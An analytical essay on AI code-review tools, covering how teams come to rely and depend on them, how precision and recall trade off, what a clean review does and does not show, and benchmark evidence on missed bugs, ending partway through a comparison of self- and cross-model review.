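# How engineering teams come to rely on dependable AI tools, and what happens when the tools fail

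## AI code review and the remark about losing a safety net

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the change goes in. It is one of the oldest safeguards in software engineering, but it is slow because reading code properly takes time and concentration. Many companies now also use an AI reviewer, which reads a proposed change and comments on the faults it finds. Teams start to rely on such a tool once it works well. This can be sensible, but it can also lead people to check less themselves, lose practice at checking, or be stuck when the tool stops working.

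### One change, from writing to merging

For example, a program fetches data from another company's server, which sometimes refuses requests with a "too many requests" reply that usually includes how long to wait. A developer wants the program to wait and try again. The developer can write the code or give the task to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps, running tools as it goes.

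Either way, the next step is a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase submitted for checking before anyone merges it. It shows the lines added and removed (the "diff") and a short description of what the change should do.

Automated tests then run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. They are fast, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the developer's test server always includes a waiting time when it refuses a request, the tests can pass even if the code fails when that time is missing.

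The AI reviewer looks for problems the tests missed. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The review starts when the author moves the pull request from draft to ready. Codex compares the stated purpose of the change with the diff, follows the connections into the rest of the codebase, runs the code and its tests, and posts its findings on the pull request. In the same thread, the author can ask Codex to make the fix, or request another review limited to a specific concern, such as security holes.

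The bug in the example is that the program can retry forever if a refusal doesn't include a waiting time. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* shows the company's own AI reviewer flagging almost the same bug and proposing a limit on retries.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, check the candidates to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25.

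A human reviewer reads the change last and either approves it or sends it back. After approval, someone merges the pull request into the codebase. The AI companies have been careful to leave approval to humans. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, its tool's findings neither approve nor block a pull request. When GitHub launched its reviewer, in *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025), it presented the tool as something to work with while waiting for a human. In principle, AI review adds a check without removing any, but nothing in the software makes the human read as closely as before.

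Precision and recall measure how good a reviewer is. Precision is the share of its comments that point to real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. For example, a batch of pull requests might contain ten real faults, and the reviewer might leave eight comments, six of which each correctly identify a different fault. Its precision would be 6/8, or 75%, and its recall would be 6/10, or 60%. The two wrong comments annoy the author straight away, but nobody notices the four missed faults until later.

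In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, who works on OpenAI's reviewer, explained the trade-off between precision, the share of reported issues that are real, and recall, the share of real issues that get reported. When GPT-5 is told to report every possible issue, it reports many, with high recall and poor precision. When it is told to report only serious bugs that the developer would surely fix, precision rises and recall falls. OpenAI leaned towards precision.

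### The remark

On 15 September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model with specific training in code review, along with a podcast featuring co-founder Greg Brockman and Codex engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* quotes the podcast on where the AI code reviewer came from.

As the amount of code at OpenAI grew, the amount of review people had to do became the bottleneck. So the Codex team built a reviewer that works out what a change is supposed to achieve and then checks whether the code achieves it. It could find problems that would have taken some of OpenAI's best reviewers hours to find. OpenAI released it internally first, where it went well and sped teams up. People were "upset actually when it broke", because they felt they were "losing that safety net".

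Latent Space prints the passage without naming the speaker, so it is safest to attribute it to OpenAI staff. Sottiaux is a reasonable guess, because he also called Codex review a "safety net" in an interview that Software Engineering Daily published in January 2026. He said it was hard to think of a world without it, given the critical flaws it catches every day and the time it saves. But colleagues pick up each other's phrases, so this doesn't prove that he was the speaker.

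Whoever said it, the remark is an anecdote. The quoted passage omits how many people were upset, how long the breakage lasted, and whether engineers held their changes until the reviewer returned or merged them anyway. The remark was also made on launch day, and a story about colleagues missing the product is good advertising.

Still, the remark deserves more attention than most launch-day talk. The people who were upset worked at the company that built the tool, and presumably knew its limits better than most customers would. They had also been without it until recently, so if they felt exposed when it went away, that feeling had developed quickly.

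### What OpenAI has reported since

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 post with the same title as the talk, describes more fully how the reviewer works and how OpenAI uses it. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff, perhaps with a little surrounding code. That is quick, but a change that looks fine by itself can still break something in another file. OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the project's whole code repository and let it run code. It then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

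In September, OpenAI said the tool reviewed "the vast majority" of its internal pull requests and caught hundreds of issues every day, often before a human review began. By December it reviewed every internal pull request, and many engineers also ran it on their own machines before submitting code. Outside OpenAI, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day as of October 2025.

Trębacz and colleagues also reported that authors changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

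These numbers are respectable for a tool that interrupts people at work, but they measure quality less precisely than they seem to. An author may accept a wrong comment because a small edit is less trouble than an argument, or put off acting on a correct one. Only some people leave reactions, and their snap judgements can be wrong. Trębacz admitted to dismissing comments on old code more than once and then finding, after an hour of investigation, that Codex was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge code they did not maintain.

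The bigger gap is that none of these response figures measures recall. Neither the share of comments acted on nor the thumbs-up count includes faults that drew no comment. OpenAI says in its December post that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug-fix work. This is the closest the post comes to an outcome measure, and it would be the most useful figure, but OpenAI gave no number.

In the same post, Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start treating a clean review, in which the AI reviewer raises no problems, as a guarantee of safety when it is only one layer of defence. They wanted people to see the reviewer as support for careful judgement, not a replacement for it.

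In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the review to verify code. They might assume that its approval meant the code was safe to deploy. Trębacz said the problem was "not that prominent now" but needed watching.

That reassurance rests on a proxy, which is how often problems get through despite review. Tracking this is sensible, but it measures the combined performance of the tool and the people. If engineers began to read half as carefully and the AI reviewer caught nearly everything they used to catch, the count of faults that get through would barely move. The change in the team's habits would show up in the count only later, once the tool missed something that a careful human would have seen. So the talk is decent evidence that reliance had not yet done much visible damage at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about how much reliance there was.

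### How widely teams now use AI review

AI code review is also common outside OpenAI. Microsoft's internal AI reviewer was processing more than 600,000 pull requests a month in 2025, nearly 90% of the company's total, according to Winaero's *Microsoft expands use of AI in code reviews*. In March 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's software, reported that its Copilot reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Use had grown tenfold in under a year, and more than 12,000 organisations were running it automatically on every pull request. Copilot left no comment in 29% of its reviews, so developers see clean reviews very often.

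Anthropic, which runs its reviewer on nearly every internal pull request, gave much the same reasons as OpenAI for building one. Code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, review had become the bottleneck, and customers complained that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% with it. The tool found issues in 84% of reviews of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of reviews of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, though they may not have marked every incorrect one.

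The share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the AI reviewer was introduced. Some of the pull requests that had previously passed without such comments surely needed none, but if the AI's findings were mostly right, human reviewers must have only skimmed a fair share of them. In one case Anthropic describes, a one-line change to a live service would have broken its login checks. Changes like this normally get a quick approval, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone. A team whose reviewers are already stretched gains a lot from the tool but is poorly placed to cope without it.

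Coverage figures don't measure whether anyone reads the reviews. GitHub evidently saw this as a gap, because in April 2026 it began separating "active" users of its reviewer, who engage with what it posts, from "passive" ones, whose pull requests only pass through it. *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (GitHub, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an administrator who reports that the tool covers 100% of repositories and that 60% of users engage with its reviews. The distinction matters, but a passive user may be reading every line independently of the tool or reading nothing.

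The amount of code to review keeps growing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that developers pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in the year to September 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Agents supply much of the new work. In September alone they started 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the number in March, and their share of the total rose from 17% to more than 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). The time people have for reading code has not grown sixfold since March. The review bottleneck now looks much worse than the one that led OpenAI to build its reviewer in 2025.

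### What the remark leaves open

OpenAI's engineers may have come to depend on the AI reviewer's speed, since its comments often arrived before a human had started reading. Or they may have depended on its depth, which would otherwise have taken a senior colleague an afternoon to match, or on the feeling that somebody had looked at the code. Engineers can make up for lost speed by accepting a slower day, but an in-depth review is harder to replace at short notice. They could lose the reassurance without the code getting any worse.

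We can't tell from the remark whether the engineers had become less careful while they had the AI reviewer. They may have been as careful as before, just as a person can be annoyed when the smoke alarm breaks and still be careful with the stove. But developers may also have begun submitting rougher work, or human reviewers may have begun to look only where the AI had left a comment. The engineers would probably be upset about losing the tool in any of these cases.

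If people waited for the AI reviewer to come back after it broke, their work was delayed. If they kept merging at the usual pace, any problems it would have caught that day went into the codebase unless a human caught them. Either way, they knew the tool was down. When a working reviewer misses a bug and returns a clean review, people don't know there is anything to be upset about.

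## Reliance, dependence and over-reliance

A team relies on a tool when it acts on the tool's output, or on the absence of a warning, without fully checking for itself. For example, a developer relies on an AI reviewer when they glance at a diff, see that the reviewer found no problems, and merge the change. A team depends on a tool when people have arranged their work around it, for instance by setting aside fewer hours for human review, so that losing it would be disruptive. Over-reliance means relying on a tool more than its performance on the task justifies.

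You can see reliance by watching someone work. Testing for dependence requires taking the tool away, or at least threatening to. Over-reliance is the hardest to establish, because you need to know how often the tool is wrong on the kind of task it is being used for.

### How much reliance is too much

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions usually judge reliance by the outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the common definition: over-reliance is accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes the same threshold. By this standard, Trębacz under-relied on Codex by dismissing its correct comments on old code.

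The outcome test is easy to apply, but it blames people for bad luck. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, proposed a more careful definition. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, because agreement can't show who is following whom. The reliance level is the probability that the person then goes with the AI:

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

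Here, a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation, and y_H is what the person thought before seeing it. People over-rely if their γ is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information.

Suppose a developer suspects a fault in 100 changes where the AI reviewer found nothing. Sixty are routine, and the AI is right on 80% of them. The other 40 involve a live payment system that the AI can't see, and it is right on only 30% of those. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a rational developer goes with the AI on the 60 routine changes and with their own suspicion on the rest, so their γ is 60%. They make the right call 76 times and accept 12 wrong clean reviews. Under the outcome test, those 12 are cases of over-reliance, but under the definition from Guo and colleagues, the developer hasn't over-relied.

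A developer who sides with the AI 90 times over-relies on it and can be right at most 64 times. But a developer who sides with it 60 times, choosing the cases at random, can expect to be right only 52 times. This second developer relies on the AI the right number of times, but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss.

The formula assumes that people form their own view first. Someone who merges code because the review found no faults, without reading the code themselves, has no y_H to compare. But we can still ask what a person would do if they knew how many faults the reviewer misses in that kind of code and how much harm a missed fault could do.

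### Having one without the others

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Hardly any programmers read those instructions, so they rely on compilers almost completely. They also depend on them almost completely, since most software work would stop without them. But compilers are so rarely wrong that checking their output would waste most people's time. Relying on them this much isn't over-reliance, except in a few fields where a rare error could kill someone.

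A team may read every comment from its AI reviewer, investigate each one, and still review the whole diff. Such a team uses the tool constantly but barely relies on it. If the tool vanished, the team would lose some good catches and otherwise carry on. Some engineers do seem to use AI tools often without being very attached to them. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers in April 2025 how disappointed they would be if their AI tools went away. About 61% used the tools daily, yet the answers were spread fairly evenly across the scale.

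A third team merges code based only on a clean review from the tool. It relies on the tool completely, but whether it over-relies depends on the change. A clean review may be enough for the wording of a help page but far too little for a login check. The team may still hardly depend on the tool, because its engineers can go back to reading code right away if they still have the time and skill.

A team can depend on a tool without relying on its judgement. For example, a company might block every change until an AI review has run, even though a human also reads every line. If the AI reviewer goes down, nobody can merge. The only impossible combination is over-reliance without reliance, because over-reliance means relying on a tool too much.

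Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance and "overdependence" as a pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement and learning, and they say each can arise without the other. The term "overdependence" already implies criticism, but dependence in the plainer sense is not necessarily a problem, since programmers routinely depend on compilers.

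### The developers who held back their tasks

The best evidence that developers depend on AI tools comes from an experiment that this dependence partly undermined. In August 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began a study to measure how much AI tools speed developers up. It collected data from 57 experienced open-source developers on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. Developers described each task in advance, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. They recorded how long the work took, and METR paid them $50 an hour.

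Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Others were unwilling to take part at all. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

For the ten developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

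METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones that AI helps most. It had also cut pay from the earlier study's $150 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

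The held-back tasks are stronger evidence of dependence than a remark on a podcast, because people passed up paid work to avoid losing the tool. Some had also changed which kinds of task they attempted, and some did unrelated work while an agent was running, which suggests that they had arranged their work around the tool. But these developers feared losing a coding agent, which does the work, so the study doesn't show how people feel about losing a reviewer that checks it.

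METR's later research is more informative about the value of AI than about working without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence. It had Claude estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, some respondents named sums larger than their entire estimated pay, and employers receive most of the value of faster work.

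METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared participants who worked on the same problem in November using one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone gets the same task and an AI, this design avoids the problem of held-back tasks, but it can't measure what happens to people without AI.

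### Does refusing to work without AI mean that it harms you?

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, read the February post as showing developers "so reliant on AI that they won't work without it". It is tempting to go one step further and conclude that the tools are doing these developers harm. Spelled out, that argument needs four premises:

1. Developers refuse to work without AI.
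2. They refuse because they have come to need it, and not just because working without it is a bad deal.
3. People who need it check its work less carefully than they should, or have lost some of their ability to work unaided.
4. The resulting harm is greater than the benefit of the tool.

METR's study supports a weaker version of the claim that developers refuse to work without AI. A large minority of participants withheld some tasks, and an unknown number of developers chose not to take part. But participants submitted hundreds of tasks knowing that they might have to do them without AI.

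The argument first goes wrong in its claim about need. Suppose the developer who avoided tasks that needed 2 hours with AI and 20 without would have done such a task anyway. Outside the study, it takes 2 hours and earns nothing. Inside the study, the developer has an even chance of earning $100 for 2 hours' work or $1,000 for 20. That averages $550 for 9 extra hours, or about $61 an hour, which many experienced developers would turn down without being dependent on AI. At the old rate of $150 an hour, the same gamble would have paid about $183 for each extra hour. The pay cut therefore matters a great deal, and so does the developers' belief in the speed-up, which METR thinks is the main reason they held tasks back.

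METR timed tasks but didn't test whether participants had become less careful or less skilled. Some developers said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote, but these reports don't show how many faults they missed. METR also didn't weigh any harm against the benefits. The last two premises may still be true, but they need other evidence.

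### The case for not worrying

People get the most out of a dependable tool by arranging their work around it. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on measuring productivity. A software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. If the engineer keeps producing documents and pull requests in the same ratio, output rises by 67%. But if the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the best plan is to keep splitting the time equally. The engineer then produces four documents and four pull requests, and the value of the day rises by 124%.

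Nearly half of that gain comes from changing the mix of work, and the new mix would also make losing the tool painful. An engineer who kept every old habit so as never to miss the AI would give up much of the gain.

On this view, people can be expected to regret losing a useful tool. If OpenAI's reviewer had broken and nobody had minded, that would have suggested it wasn't very useful. Some loss of skill may be acceptable too. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that one can argue this about mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm.

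### What the feeling of need leaves out

Most of that seems right for compilers and calculators, whose performance is well known. With newer tools, people can badly misjudge how much the tools help them.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's earlier study, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. As in the later study, a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

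The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying it to other settings or future systems. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, though. They knew their code well and had just done the work, yet they thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They could easily have been upset to lose a tool that was slowing them down.

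Engineers who judge an AI tool's speedup accurately can still overestimate what they lose when it fails. In METR's example, the engineer now plans four documents and four pull requests a day. If the AI breaks that morning, the same list takes 24 hours by hand. The engineer feels the loss of a tool that tripled output, a gain of 200%, but the gain in value was 124%. METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Losing the ability to do these tasks is annoying but may not matter much. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found a similar gap between activity and results. AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

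As with OpenAI's engineers, a team's feeling that it needs a tool doesn't show how carefully it was checking the tool's work. A team that stopped reading code months ago may even be more upset by an outage than one that kept reading every line, because it now has to choose between a day of unfamiliar work and merging code unchecked. Its distress would come partly from complacency, which means checking an automated system less than one should, so a manager would be wrong to take that distress as proof of the tool's quality.

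Dependence is a risk rather than a harm in itself, and it may be well worth taking, depending on how often the tool fails and what people can do when it does. Ibrahim and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models were not yet reliable enough for dependence on them to be as acceptable as dependence on calculators. Models have improved a lot since then, but teams still have to make that comparison task by task, and a team can't do so if it has never measured its reviewer's recall.

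METR has suggested taking away people's AI access for a month, with some probability, rather than asking them what they would give up. This would show much more about what the tools are worth. Measuring vigilance would also require counting the faults people catch by themselves, both before and during the month without the tools.

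## What a clean AI review shows and what it does not

To judge whether it relies too much on an AI reviewer, a team needs to know how often code that gets a clean review still contains a bug. A clean review means only that the reviewer reported nothing. It may have detected possible problems without reporting them, because the companies that build these tools deliberately set a high bar for reporting.

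### Why trusted reviewers comment sparingly

Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, even if it works well on paper. They therefore want the expected benefit of each comment from OpenAI's reviewer to outweigh its expected cost, and they look for findings that maximise:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the finding is right, and C_saved is the cost avoided by catching the problem. C_verification is the cost of having a human check the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage done by a wrong comment.

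OpenAI's post gives no values for these quantities, but made-up ones show how the rule works. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. A comment about a serious bug that would take ten hours to clean up later is worth making even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. If a minor bug would take 30 minutes to fix later, the chance has to be above 60%. A comment about a typo that would take five minutes to fix later isn't worth making even if it's certain to be right, because checking it takes longer than that. So a reviewer that follows the rule perfectly will still leave out many real faults.

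How much a comment helps also depends on what would have happened without it. It saves an hour if a colleague would have spotted the bug an hour later, but it might prevent an outage if nobody else is reading the code. Under the rule, the reviewer should therefore comment more as the team relies on it more, including when it is less certain. A threshold that was right when people read every line will be too high once they stop, and it will stay too high until somebody lowers it.

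OpenAI knowingly accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments that developers would trust. It makes the opposite choice when it trains coding models, where the automated checks can be over-sensitive because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no developer has to read the false alarms.

Other companies have moved the same way. GitHub aimed for thoroughness when it started building its Copilot reviewer in 2024, but by March 2026 it had come to believe that "silence is better than noise". *CR-Bench* (2026), which introduced a test set for AI reviewers, reports that engineers said noisy comments hurt their productivity and put them off using the tools. According to OpenAI's product documentation, Codex reviews on GitHub flag only high-priority issues (P0 and P1).

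An AI reviewer can find a bug and leave it out of its review. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, warns that this can happen with instructions such as "be conservative" or "don't nitpick". The model may investigate the code just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but leave out those it thinks the instructions exclude. Precision typically rises, but measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic suggests asking the model to report every finding with a confidence level and severity, then filtering the list in a separate step.

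How often a tool returns a clean review depends on its settings as well as the code. Copilot leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews, while Codex leaves none on 64% of the pull requests it wrote entirely itself. Codex's higher rate could be due to better code or a higher threshold for commenting.

### The risk that remains

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, and 100 of them contain a serious bug. The AI reviewer flags 60 of those 100, so its recall is 60%. It also raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 sound changes. The other 895 changes get a clean review, but 40 of them contain a serious bug.

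Before the review, a given change had a 10% chance of having a serious bug. After a clean review, the chance is 40/895, or about 4.5%. That is a useful reduction of more than half, but about one in 22 changes with a clean review still has a serious bug that will remain unless a human catches it.

The result depends heavily on recall. The table keeps the 45 false alarms and changes only the number of bugs that the reviewer catches.

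| Recall | Serious bugs missed | Clean reviews | Clean reviews that hide a serious bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |

Now suppose developers complain about noise, and the company raises the tool's threshold for commenting. False alarms fall from 45 to 9, and the number of bugs caught falls from 60 to 50. Precision rises from 57% to 85%, so the tool looks much better to developers. But because ten more bugs get through, the risk after a clean review rises from 4.5% to 5.3%. Developers wouldn't notice this from the comments, and the improved comments might well lead them to trust clean reviews more.

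The starting risk matters too. If all 1,000 changes touched a complicated payment system, and 300 of them had serious bugs as a result, the original reviewer would miss 120 of those 300. About 15% of the changes it passed would have a serious bug. A change to that system would be more likely to have a serious bug after a clean review than an ordinary change would be with no review.

### How many bugs the tools catch

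Measuring recall requires code with known bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind, CRBugBench. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

Researchers created 1,000 public tasks from bugs in the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged. The other half were reported and fixed after merging, and the researchers traced each of these back to the pull request that introduced it. They used the same method to create 800 more tasks from two large private codebases at one company. When they checked a random sample of 40 bugs by hand, 37 were real and detectable from the available context.

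In each task, an AI agent gets the project as it stood at the time, the proposed change, and the change's title and description. It isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings by severity, and three AI models vote on whether any of the top five matches the known bug.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the public bugs. Its reviews cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Progress has been fast and newer models are out, so today's best reviewers probably do better.

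Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. The lower figure is more relevant to a team that uses the tool as a safety net, because it covers bugs that had already got past whatever checks the project had. It is also close to the 60% in the example above.

The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. But Yang and colleagues found that this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. They suggest that private code also requires specialist knowledge that models didn't get from training. Models may also have memorized some of the public projects, including the later bug fixes, which would inflate the public scores. Either way, a company with a large private codebase shouldn't assume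 that its AI reviewer catches 70% of bugs.

Recall also varied with the type of change. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, and nearly twice as high if it was severe. The odds fell as changes got longer or mixed more kinds of file. They were also about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix rather than a new feature, possibly because the agent mainly checked whether the fix worked and checked less for what else it broke. A clean review is therefore much better evidence for a short, self-contained change than for a long one that mixes many kinds of file.

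When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Among the leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug and 80.2% reported something about that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

Some agents also trusted what the pull request's author had written. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both described the intended behavior. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A confident description can therefore lead to a clean review of code that doesn't match it.

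CRBugBench also gives an idea of how much recall agents lose when they report only important findings, as its default prompt told them to. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall rose from 65.6% to 71.3% on bugs found before merging and from 49.0% to 54.0% on bugs found later. It reported roughly one to two more findings per review, and the cost fell slightly. Opus 5, which already reported about six findings per review, gained almost nothing. Since the models were good at putting the important findings first, a long ranked list may be a better compromise than a short one. But the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the extra findings were wrong.

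Other benchmarks give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, and the best found about a third of the known bugs. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, which is now old, and some systems had access only to the diff. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested tools including Codex and Claude Code and found that they identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Yang and colleagues object to using human comments as the answer key, because some comments are trivial and human reviewers miss things too.

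I would put more weight on CRBugBench for current tools, but it can include only bugs that somebody eventually found. If some bugs are hard for both people and AI to notice, they are missing from the test, and real recall is lower than the score. A miss in the benchmark also isn't always a clean review. With six findings per review, Opus 5 would often have commented on something else while missing the known bug. A developer who fixed everything on the list might feel just as safe as one who got no comments.

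### Why adoption rates don't measure recall

Most teams have no list of known bugs to check a reviewer against, so they look at how often developers act on its comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from humans.

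The measure behind this poor result for AI is strict. It counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changed the same line, the new code resembled the suggestion more than it resembled the original, and the change survived until the pull request was merged. OpenAI's 52.7% figure counts any code change that addressed the comment, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the code in a different way. Many of those suggestions had presumably pointed to a real problem. Developers adopted a smaller share of suggestions from AI than from humans, but the totals were similar, at about 14,600 and 14,500, because the agents made over three times as many.

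Like OpenAI's response figures, these adoption rates leave out bugs the reviewer didn't comment on. If a reviewer makes ten comments on code with 100 bugs, and developers adopt nine of those comments, its adoption rate is 90% and its recall is at most about 9%.

Real tools can come close to this. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Some of its other comments may have found real bugs that weren't in the answer key. Still, a team that judged the tool by its comments would think it was a good reviewer and learn very little about what it missed.

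Merge rates have a similar problem. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers with those that had comments only from humans. Developers merged 45.20% of the AI-reviewed pull requests and 68.37% of the human-reviewed ones. The study also looked at 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed, searching the comments for keywords about crashes, security holes and other important problems. On 60.2% of those pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments counted as important.

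The study concludes that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but it didn't measure noise in the pull requests that developers merged, so we can't tell whether those had better comments. Perhaps humans just don't bother to review changes nobody wants. Rejecting a bad change is also a success for code review. The data include only pull requests with at least one review comment, so they leave out clean reviews where nobody commented.

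### When the same model writes and reviews

In the 1,000-change example, the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's. They may not be if the same model does both jobs. The program described earlier retries forever when a server refuses a request without giving a waiting time. If a coding agent wrote it on the assumption that servers always give one, a reviewer built on the same model may make the same assumption and miss the bug. The agent's tests may also rest on that assumption, in which case the change would pass both the tests and the review.

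The same AI product often both writes and reviews a pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests on public GitHub with at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of them the same product had done both. Three of the four products they compared made 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on other products'. This is some evidence against the idea that products review their own work more leniently, but the pull requests differed in other ways, and a review with more comments can still miss the bug. The same product can also use different models to write and review code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say their data can't show whether writers and reviewers share blind spots.

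Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude had produced. Claude then reviewed the same work twice in separate sessions. Of the errors that at least one review caught, both caught 52.2%. When one of the two reviews came from another model, both caught between 37% and 46%. Two Claude reviews together caught 42.7% of all the planted errors, while one from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%.

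But that pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The experiment was also small, and the records for the Claude reviews were incomplete.

The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review their own or each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version.

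| Writer | Correct without review | After review by GPT-5.5 | After review by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

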